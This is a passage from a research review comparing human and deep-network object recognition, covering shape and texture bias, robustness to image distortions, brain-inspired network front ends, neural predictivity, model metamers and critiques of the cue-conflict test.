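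The averages combine two groups of images with different results. On 12 sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were still more accurate than the best models, and more accurate models did make more human-like errors. All five sets weaken surface texture or make it misleading, which may be why a model has to use more human-like features to do well on them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the repainted photographs also have misleading textures but belong to the first group.

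The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Training without labels made little difference in itself. Three networks trained with SimCLR performed unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images, but networks trained with labels on the altered images used for SimCLR did just as well. This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues had found for shape bias.

CLIP's relatively human-like errors were harder to explain. Noisy Student had trained on nearly as many images without making such errors, so the number of images alone could not explain them. To test whether CLIP had merely learned from better labels, the team used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not help. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did surprisingly badly, so the training task alone was not enough either. The advantage seems to depend on both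 task and architecture.

Adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, did not make ResNet-50 robust to large random ones. As the perturbation budget in training grew, its shape bias increased steadily and its error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240, but its accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by about half.

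Networks might agree so closely with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. If so, changing the training data should affect a network's errors more than changing its design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was also trained on ImageNet. Its error consistency with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead was only 0.10. The difference was smaller for other images and almost disappeared for silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67).

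The accuracy comparison probably understates what people can do, because they again saw each picture only briefly and might have recognised more with more time.

### Very large models and image generators

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues at Google (2023) described ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, more than 800 times as many as ResNet-50. They reported that robustness improved with scale and that the model's preference for shape was closer to people's than that of any earlier model.

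Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, then found an even stronger preference for shape in models that nobody had built for classification. They used programs that make pictures from written descriptions, including Imagen and Stable Diffusion. These two are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They can classify a picture as follows:

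1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each category, have the model remove the noise while guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original picture.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average difference.

The method is far too slow for practical use because the model has to reconstruct the picture many times. The table compares it with ordinary classifiers on the 17 sets from 2021. People's average shape bias is 96%.

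| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one description per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen had the highest shape bias and the most human-like errors, but ViT-22B was nine percentage points more accurate. A strong preference for shape is therefore not necessary for the highest accuracy on these images. Imagen was also much worse than people on rotated and high-pass filtered pictures. Measured shape bias also depends on how the team worded the categories. The two rows for CLIP are for the same network with the same weights, but its shape bias was 57% with one wording and 80% with the other.

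Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model rely on coarse structure, because noise destroys fine texture first. Across 60 models, the ones that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). The team then trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too. But with noisy test images its accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 56% to 43%, which means that much of the extra shape bias came with worse recognition.

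Imagen also received every picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, so it is hard to attribute the result to image generation itself. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduced the generators' advantage.

Chang Ortega's team tried to isolate the effect of the training objective. They trained 11 versions of one network, keeping the architecture and training data the same but varying the balance between two goals: predicting the label and modelling which images are likely to occur. On all six comparisons with people, including error consistency and shape bias, the most human-like version used a mixture of the two goals, often in roughly equal parts. The objective therefore has some effect of its own, but learning to model images is not enough to make a network human-like.

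Adding a language model did not guarantee a preference for shape either. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured the shape bias of models that answer questions about pictures. The size of the language model made no consistent difference, and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model of this kind, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study.

### Were the distortions already in the training data?

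In 2018, networks trained on one distortion beat people at recognising images with that distortion. Networks trained on web images may have benefited in the same way on a larger scale, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web images with descriptions, and easily found pictures like those in the older benchmark ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean only that a network had trained on similar pictures.

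Li's team created six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different picture of a similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws it as bent line segments that keep the colours but break up the contours.
- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips and separates the colour channels.
- **Stickers** covers parts of the picture with patches of other images.
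- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. On a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, it is about 70 from LAION, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. Models are also less accurate on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its distortions are novel, since a distortion can also reduce accuracy by destroying information. To check for this, the team trained a large vision transformer on the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

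Nineteen people classified the distorted pictures in 11,400 trials. They could look at each picture for two and a half seconds, over ten times as long as in the earlier studies, and earned a bonus for good scores. The team compared the best person with the best of 58 models at each strength of each distortion. The two scored about the same on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard.

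This is fairly strong evidence against the view that large models do well only on distortions they were trained on. But the comparison uses the best of 58 models for each condition, and a single model might not do as well across all of them. Li and colleagues also think the models probably used the background. Stickers and geometric shapes leave parts of it visible, and many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, where they could learn which backgrounds go with which objects. A model that recognises a boat by the water between the stickers is robust to stickers but still relies on a shortcut. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models.

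### People and models in 2026

The newest models in the LAION-C tests were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 examine errors more closely, but both reuse pictures and human answers from the earlier experiments. They are better evidence of how people and several model families differ than of how accurate the latest models are.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes easy images with impossible ones. They therefore ranked the 2021 conditions by how difficult people found them. For each condition, they converted accuracy to log-odds, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided by the standard deviation for those images. For example, if people averaged 95% on undistorted images and 80% with a certain blur, the log-odds would be about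 2.9 and 1.4, and a standard deviation of 0.5 would give a score of about −3.

In the hardest conditions, people were guessing and barely agreed with one another, so a model could not be expected to agree with them. In difficult but possible conditions, image-text models were the most consistently human-like, though no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another. Models were usually more accurate than people when the distortion was negligible, but people were often more accurate on heavily blurred images.

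People and networks also differ in which categories they mistake for which. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used the 2018 data to measure how often observers confuse two categories more in one direction than the other, for example by calling more cats "dog" than dogs "cat". People's confusions were uneven for 71% of category pairs, but the average difference was only about 4 percentage points. For networks, 54% of pairs were uneven, with an average difference of 14 points. Networks tend to put many different objects into the same few categories, as ResNet-152 did with "bottle".

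Networks trained on one distortion or on mixtures of noise no longer favoured particular answers so strongly. Their average differences were 3 points or less, slightly below people's. But only 50% to 58% of their pairs were uneven, so their errors still lacked the human pattern. This may be partly due to the counting method, which treats any difference above zero as uneven. These networks were more accurate than people, so they would confuse fewer pairs and have fewer that could count as uneven.

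### Coarse and fine detail

People and networks also differ in the size of the detail they use. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across an image. Broad shading has a low frequency and fur has a high one. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 8 to 16 cycles per image.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Ajay Subramanian and colleagues measured which frequencies matter for recognition. They added noise to photographs, limited to one narrow range of frequencies at a time, and recorded how much recognition suffered. If noise at a certain frequency lowers accuracy, the observer must be relying on detail of about that size, or at least be unable to ignore it.

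In tests of 14 people and 76 networks, people recognised objects through a band of spatial frequencies about one octave wide, the same width that earlier studies had found for letters and simple stripes. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide. For example, if people use detail from 8 to 16 cycles per image, a network with a three-octave band might use detail from 4 to 32. Noise at 30 cycles would then disrupt the network but hardly affect a person.

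The width, centre and peak sensitivity of a network's band together explained about half of the variation in shape bias between networks. This correlation does not show that narrowing the band would make a network prefer shape. Adversarial training widened the band further, although it made networks more resistant to attack. A wide band also helps on clear photographs, where fine detail separates similar categories, such as breeds of dog. A network that ignored this detail would probably lose some accuracy on ImageNet.

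### Blur, infant vision and children

If networks rely too much on fine detail, blurring some of their training images should help. Much of what people see is blurred, because vision is sharp only in a small area around the centre of gaze and only near the distance at which the eyes are focused. In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained convolutional networks on a mixture of clear and blurred images. These networks were more sensitive to shape than ordinary networks, and more robust to blur and several kinds of noise.

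This seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that training on one distortion does not carry over to others. One of the networks in that study was trained on blurred images and still scored close to chance on noisy ones. But the noise in that test was heavy, and the pictures were also grey and low in contrast, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. Blur may also be more useful to train on than noise. It removes fine detail, so the network has to learn coarser features, which survive many other kinds of damage.

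In Hermann's experiments, blur alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias only slightly. Larger gains required several more changes and reduced ImageNet accuracy somewhat. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, and the programme of the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026) session lists a poster by Connor Parde on training networks with degraded images to align them with people.

Lu and colleagues' "developmental visual diet" changed the order of training as well as the images. Newborn babies have blurred vision, see little colour and detect only strong contrasts. The team combined decades of measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop, and used them to alter the training images so that a network starts with what a baby sees and gradually moves on to what an adult sees.

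They report that networks trained this way relied very strongly on shape, recognised abstract shapes better, and were more resistant to both distortions and adversarial attacks. On some of these tests, the networks outperformed much larger models trained on far more data. If other groups confirm the results, a single change in training will have improved several kinds of robustness at once, which neither adversarial training nor a larger training set has reliably done.

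Testing children helps show how much visual experience robust recognition requires. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and networks. Even the four- to six-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet, and they relied on shape much as adults do. The researchers also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that children need relatively little data compared with the networks that match human robustness.

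That conclusion depends on what counts as an image. A child who makes three glances a second for twelve hours a day will have made about 240 million by the age of five. A network that goes through ImageNet 100 times processes over 100 million images, many of them repeats. By this rough count, the child has had about twice as much visual input, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference in robustness. Most of the child's glances fall on the same few rooms, people and toys, but they show each object from many sides. The difference could come from this kind of experience or from the visual system that children are born with, and the study cannot separate the two.

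## Whether networks that resemble the brain see more robustly, 2020 to 2026

If children are robust partly because of the visual system they are born with, building some of that system into a network might make it more robust too. Researchers have tried this both by copying what physiologists know about V1 and by training networks to respond like recorded neurons. The first results supported the idea that networks become more robust as they become more like the brain, but later studies found networks that improved in only one of these respects.

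### A model of V1 in front of a network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and how accurate the networks remained under very weak attacks. One attack could change each pixel value by only 1/1020 of the brightness range, a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Networks that predicted V1 better also resisted the attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best, although their training used no neural data. Without these three, the correlation was still 0.73.

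A correlation could not show that likeness to V1 makes a network robust, so the team built the likeness in. In their VOneNets, a fixed simulation of V1 called the VOneBlock replaces the first block of layers in an ordinary network. It processes an image in three steps:

1. It applies Gabor filters, whose orientations, sizes and stripe widths the team drew at random from the ranges that physiologists had measured in primates.
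2. It treats half of its 512 channels as simple cells, keeping positive responses and replacing negative ones with 0. The other half are complex cells, each of which combines two filters whose phases differ by 90°.
3. It adds random noise to every response, with a variance equal to the size of the response. The spike counts of real neurons vary by about this much from one showing of an image to the next.

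The team scaled the responses to match V1 activity over 25 milliseconds, during which a neuron fires an average of 0.324 spikes in response to an image. The typical noise is then √0.324, or about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response. But the VOneBlock has 512 channels at each of 56 by 56 positions, or about 1.6 million units, so later layers can average out much of the noise. Those layers are trained on ImageNet in the usual way, while the VOneBlock stays fixed during training.

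The table gives the accuracy of four versions of ResNet-50. The corruptions are those of ImageNet-C.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Unaltered images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With a VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on adversarial noise and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

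The VOneBlock made networks nearly as resistant to these attacks as adversarial training did, with a much smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the strongest attack changed pixel values by only 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet, so the 51.1% is not comparable with RobustBench scores. On corrupted images, the gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

Because the VOneBlock is random, it might only have hidden the gradient from the attacker, like many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated. The team therefore averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack, and confirmed that larger attack budgets lowered accuracy, eventually to zero. When they trained a network with the noise but switched it off during attacks, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. The noise had therefore helped the later layers learn more robust features, as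 well as hindering the attacker.

Dapello and colleagues then changed one part of the block at a time. Training without the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, far more than any other change, yet the block predicted V1 almost as well as before. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in V1, made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack. Neither result fits the idea that a better match to V1, as measured by neural predictivity, makes a network robust. Adding noise alone to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 improved the network's robustness less than half as much as the full VOneBlock did.

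Neural predictivity may not capture the property that mattered most. Neurons are noisy, but the measure counts only their repeatable responses, so a network cannot raise its score by being noisy.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) extended the approach to the visual processing that comes before V1. They aimed to improve robustness to common corruptions, where the original VOneBlock had helped least.

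### Training on recordings from monkeys

A network's front end can copy V1 because physiologists have a good formula for V1 cells, but no one has such a formula for IT. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) therefore recorded from IT in six macaques and trained networks to match the recordings while still recognising objects. They checked the match on animals left out of the training.

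Networks that matched IT more closely made errors more like people's and became more resistant to adversarial attack. But these improvements did not extend to kinds of object missing from the IT recordings used for training, as they should have if the networks had learned a general way of seeing. The networks may instead have learned better features for the few categories in the recordings, and a larger set of recordings might have a broader effect.

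Human judgements are much easier to collect than recordings from monkeys. The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable* describes AligNet, a method by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues. They adjusted an image-text model to fit people's judgements of which objects are alike, used it to score the similarity of millions of images, and trained other networks on the scores. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This gain in robustness to distribution shift came from matching human similarity judgements, without any neural data.

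### The fall in neural predictivity

Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that more accurate networks predicted neural responses in IT better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested newer networks on the same recordings. Predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in responses, and worsened above that accuracy.

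They found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes. This comparison covered hundreds of networks from one public library, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. EVA-02 (2023), one of the four, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with better predictions of IT. Among the more accurate ones, differences in size, depth, training data and the use of convolution or attention did not explain why some predicted IT better than others.

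Linsley and colleagues believe that the most accurate networks have learned features that primates do not use. They cite an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that helped most to identify the object. The team compared maps of these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match improved with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Beyond that point the match dropped steeply, and more accurate networks made more use of features such as background texture. When the team trained networks to rely on the parts that people had marked, the networks predicted IT responses better and their sensitivity to adversarial attacks became more human-like. Deep networks can therefore become more like the brain, but training them for accuracy no longer makes them so.

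Another interpretation is that larger networks have stopped improving as models of the brain but have not become worse. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions. They found that as models and data sets grew, the match to neural responses levelled off, while the match to human behaviour kept improving. Linsley's networks came from many laboratories and were trained in many different ways, so something other than accuracy could have contributed to the fall.

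The test itself could also produce lower scores. It reduces a layer's activations to fewer dimensions before fitting the regression, so a new network might still contain all the features that resemble IT, yet score lower because its other features now vary more. The standard IT recordings are also less than ideal, because part of a network's score comes from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects.

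The two teams measured different things, so their findings on human behaviour are compatible. A network can fail on the same pictures as people while relying on different parts of those pictures. Under either interpretation, the link Yamins found no longer holds among the most accurate networks, so higher accuracy is no longer a reason to expect a better model of IT.

### Model metamers

Neural predictivity measures whether a network contains features like the brain's, but not whether it ignores the same things. Recognition depends on both, since identifying an object requires ignoring irrelevant changes, such as changes in lighting. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) investigated what networks ignore by generating model metamers, which are synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations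 in a model stage as a natural image does.

The 3 by 3 edge filter has simple metamers. Its middle column of weights is 0, so a patch with rows of 0, 0, 1 and a patch with rows of 0, 1, 1 both give a response of 3. A later layer that receives only this response cannot tell the two patches apart. For a deep network, Feather and colleagues found metamers by a search:

1. Give the network a natural image and record the activations A at one stage.
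2. Start again from an image of random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of two unrelated images, and the network gives both images the same label.

In a one-way network, a metamer that closely matches the original photograph at a middle stage also matches it at every later stage, including the label, because a difference lost at one stage cannot return later. If the network discards only what people ignore, people should also put the two images in the same category.

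Participants saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers from early stages, which looked much like the photographs. They nearly always misclassified metamers from the late stages, many of which were unrecognisable. A late-stage metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the network responds to it almost as it does to the original photograph, while people no longer recognise it.

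Three of the first five networks tested ranked among the top four at the time on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural activity, so a good score on that benchmark did not prevent the failure. Networks that learned without labels also failed, as did CLIP and other networks trained on much larger datasets.

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise, but they remained much harder than natural images in every network tested. This fits the experiments in which perturbations designed on robust networks also changed people's answers, since in both cases a search through a robust network has to alter features that people can see. But resistance to attack and recognisable metamers are separate properties, because some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable without improving its robustness or its predictions of neural responses.

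Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network wrongly ignores must therefore be peculiar to that network rather than necessary for recognising objects. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compares more than 200,000 dimensions of activity in networks of varied design, and reports that the dimensions which recur across networks are also the ones most similar to activity in human brain scans. A network may thus have a set of brain-like features that it shares with other networks, along with many features found in neither brains nor other networks.

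The mismatch might also occur in early stages. *MAME* (2026), in which people's responses guide the search for metamers, found good agreement between people and models for higher-level features but a mismatch in low-level processing. One suggested reason is that the first filters of ResNet-50 are only 7 pixels wide and miss coarse patterns. V1 has a wider range of receptive fields, one of the differences the VOneBlock was meant to correct.

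### Prediction in both directions

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada looked for network units with no counterpart in the brain by using neurons to predict the network, the reverse of the usual regression. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that they recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques, using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object.

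The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons did not explain many of the networks' features. Only 288 sites were recorded, so the unexplained features might have counterparts in unrecorded neurons. Muzellec and Kar checked this by predicting each monkey's sites from the other's, which worked. The sample was therefore large enough to capture what the two monkeys share, but a network layer may contain far more features than a few hundred sites could account for.

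Increasing a network's capacity, or training it for a single task, improved its predictions of neurons but made the reverse predictions worse. This may explain how a network can predict neurons well and still make unfamiliar errors, because a larger network may gain some features that resemble IT and many more that do not. The features that matched the brain also predicted people's behaviour better, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*. If robustness depends on which features a network uses to choose its label, the unmatched ones could plausibly reduce it, but the reports describe no test of this.

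### Texture-like features in the ventral stream

All this work rests on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a network more like IT would rely more on shape. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) compared natural pictures of objects with synthetic ones that contained similar features in scrambled positions. People are extremely sensitive to this difference. Yet activity in the regions of visual cortex that respond to particular categories, such as faces, distinguished one category from another but not the natural pictures from the scrambled ones. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the arrangement.

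Brain scans average over many neurons, so single cells could carry information about arrangement that a scan would miss. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* avoids this problem by recording from IT in macaques while independently varying the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects. Like Jagadeesh and Gardner's study, it concludes that the ventral stream has its own texture bias.

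People's preference for shape then still needs an explanation. Jagadeesh and Gardner propose that category-selective regions supply a set of complex, texture-like features that other parts of the brain use for many purposes. A later area could then work out how the features are arranged by combining them with their positions. Other vision scientists suspect that the ventral stream never represents an object's complete shape and that areas outside it contribute. Another possibility is that feedback adds information about arrangement after the first sweep of neural activity. A scan that takes seconds to register a response would not separate the two.

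If the regions do work this way, it is less surprising that CORnet-S, which was modelled on the ventral stream, has a strong texture bias. The network may resemble the ventral stream well enough but lack whatever processing the brain does next. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that networks' activations contained shape information that had little influence on their answers. Training a network to match IT more closely would probably not correct this, because the training data would not include the missing step.

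### Whether texture explains neural predictivity

Networks and the ventral stream could agree mainly because both encode texture. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded EEG from 57 people as they looked at three versions of 200 pictures. The versions were the original, the object without its background, and a texture-only image in which nobody could recognise the object.

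The team then used five networks to predict the brain's responses to the original pictures. The networks' features for the texture versions predicted these responses almost as well as their features for the originals. The match between networks and people was closest when people looked at the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both networks and brains are sensitive to texture.

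Scalp recordings mix the activity of many areas, including early ones that respond to local detail in any picture. The team also made the textures with VGG-19, so the pictures kept the kind of information that such networks extract. Both problems could exaggerate the role of texture, and neither applies to recordings from single sites in IT. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form* (2026) still defends the same explanation, and links it to the finding that more accurate networks do not reliably predict neural responses better.

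If shared texture features were the whole explanation, the networks that best predict the brain should also group textures as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, using 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, woven and bumpy. For each of 12 convolutional networks, they captured texture as style transfer does, by multiplying pairs of feature maps and summing the products, then used an algorithm to group the images into 47 clusters based on these sums.

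They measured how much an image's cluster reveals about its class. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.6 bits. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing 47 classes down to seven. The score did not correlate significantly with how well the networks predicted V1, V2, V4, IT or human behaviour, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.03. With 12 networks, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.58 to be significant, so the study is good evidence against a strong link but could easily have missed a moderate one.

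*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, a second study from 2026 with de Paolis as first author, compared the internal representations of three vision transformers and one convolutional network with people's performance at recognising artificial textures of varying complexity. The transformers predicted people's performance better than the convolutional network did, and their representations resembled one another but not the convolutional network's.

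The two results are consistent if architecture affects how a network represents texture and neural predictivity does not reflect the difference. But the second study included only one convolutional network, which may not be typical. The first study also relied on sums that discard position, which people may need to tell "woven" from "striped".

Neither study refutes Loke's explanation, because "texture" has two meanings here. A brain and a network could both be sensitive to local patterns, which is enough to predict scalp recordings, but sort those patterns differently into the classes people name.

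### The critique by Bowers and the replies

The dispute over texture is one case of a more general problem. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can predict neural responses or human errors well without working like human vision. Many features vary together in ordinary photographs, so a network can predict a response from features that the brain does not use. They prefer experiments that test a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time, as psychologists do, and claim that deep networks explain almost none of the results of such experiments.

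That claim is somewhat too strong, since Jacob and colleagues had found Weber's law and the Thatcher effect in a trained network, but the central argument has held up well. For a time, high neural predictivity seemed to mean more than it did. The reversed regression, the metamers and the VOneBlock without its noise then each showed that a network can predict neural responses well yet differ from biological vision in some other way.

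In a reply published with the article, Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network rules out that model but not the whole approach. In another, DiCarlo and colleagues defended models that can make predictions from any image, along with common tests for comparing them. Most psychological theories of object recognition cannot make such predictions, because they start from parts or contours that someone has already identified. Both replies give reasons to keep building networks as models of vision, but neither makes a high score better evidence that any particular network uses the brain's mechanisms.

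Experiments that steer neurons come closer to what Bowers and colleagues want, because the researchers change an image deliberately and predict the effect in advance. Robust networks have been useful in this work. Guo and colleagues, for example, built their model for attacking IT neurons from an adversarially trained network. In 2025 Guy Gaziv and colleagues reported that subtle image changes designed with a model could push chosen sites in macaque IT towards chosen patterns of activity, and that the measured effects agreed well with the model's predictions. A model that relied on accidental correlations would be unlikely to produce this result. But in Guo's experiment, a separate layer fitted to the neurons made the predictions, and the network's own classification played no part. A network can therefore be good for steering IT and still classify images by features that IT neurons do not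 share.

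## What networks know of an object's overall shape, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can find out which features a network uses to classify objects by altering pictures instead of comparing the network with neurons. Early experiments of this kind tested whether networks use shape or texture, but "shape" can mean either local contour, such as the point of a cat's ear, or configural shape, which includes the ear's position relative to the eyes, back and tail. In 2018, Baker and colleagues proposed that networks use local contour but do not represent configural shape at all. Tests with many more pictures and networks have since shown that this is roughly true of older networks but not of the best recent ones.

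### Silhouettes with a reversed lower half

Networks can clearly use an object's outline to some extent. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) cites tests by Kubilius and colleagues in which networks correctly named about 40% of silhouettes. To test whether the arrangement of the parts contributes to this, Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. An animal's head might then face left above legs that face right. This preserves nearly all the local contour but puts some of the parts in the wrong places.

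The researchers called these pictures "Frankensteins". eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing* reports that the pictures confused people but not networks. The test is unusual because being unaffected is a sign of weakness. A network that recognises a bear by its ears will still recognise it when the legs are reversed.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out two limitations of flipping the lower half of a silhouette. The flip changes nothing if that half is symmetrical, and a black silhouette can hide small changes in arrangement. Both limitations would make the pictures less disruptive for people as well as networks, so they cannot easily explain why only people were confused.

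### Faults in the cue-conflict test

The standard measure of shape bias was not designed to separate local contour from configural shape. It also excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that recognises very few of the images can get the same score as one that recognises most of them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. If a network that gave 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers loses 400 of the texture answers, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

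The test is also flawed because it ignores most of a network's labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but the test has no rabbit category, "cat" counts as its answer. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all labels allowed, the networks' first choice matched the shape for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%. With only the test's categories allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

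The pictures are often unclear. In one, a clock texture completely hides the shape of a bear. Kim's team asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape in the original experiment partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

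Burgert and colleagues add three objections:

- The "textures" contain pieces of contour, such as parts of a clock face, so an answer that matches the texture may really be based on local shape.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

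Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture around the objects, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose by about as much as it does after training on stylised images. The icons probably matter less. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people who answered with a keyboard and were told which feature to name were still much better at identifying the shape (87% correct) than the texture (56%).

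### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert's team avoided conflicts between cues by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. To disrupt local shape as well, they used a 6 by 6 grid, which gives pieces about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

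The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one had a more modern training procedure, with stronger data augmentation and a longer schedule.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
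| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

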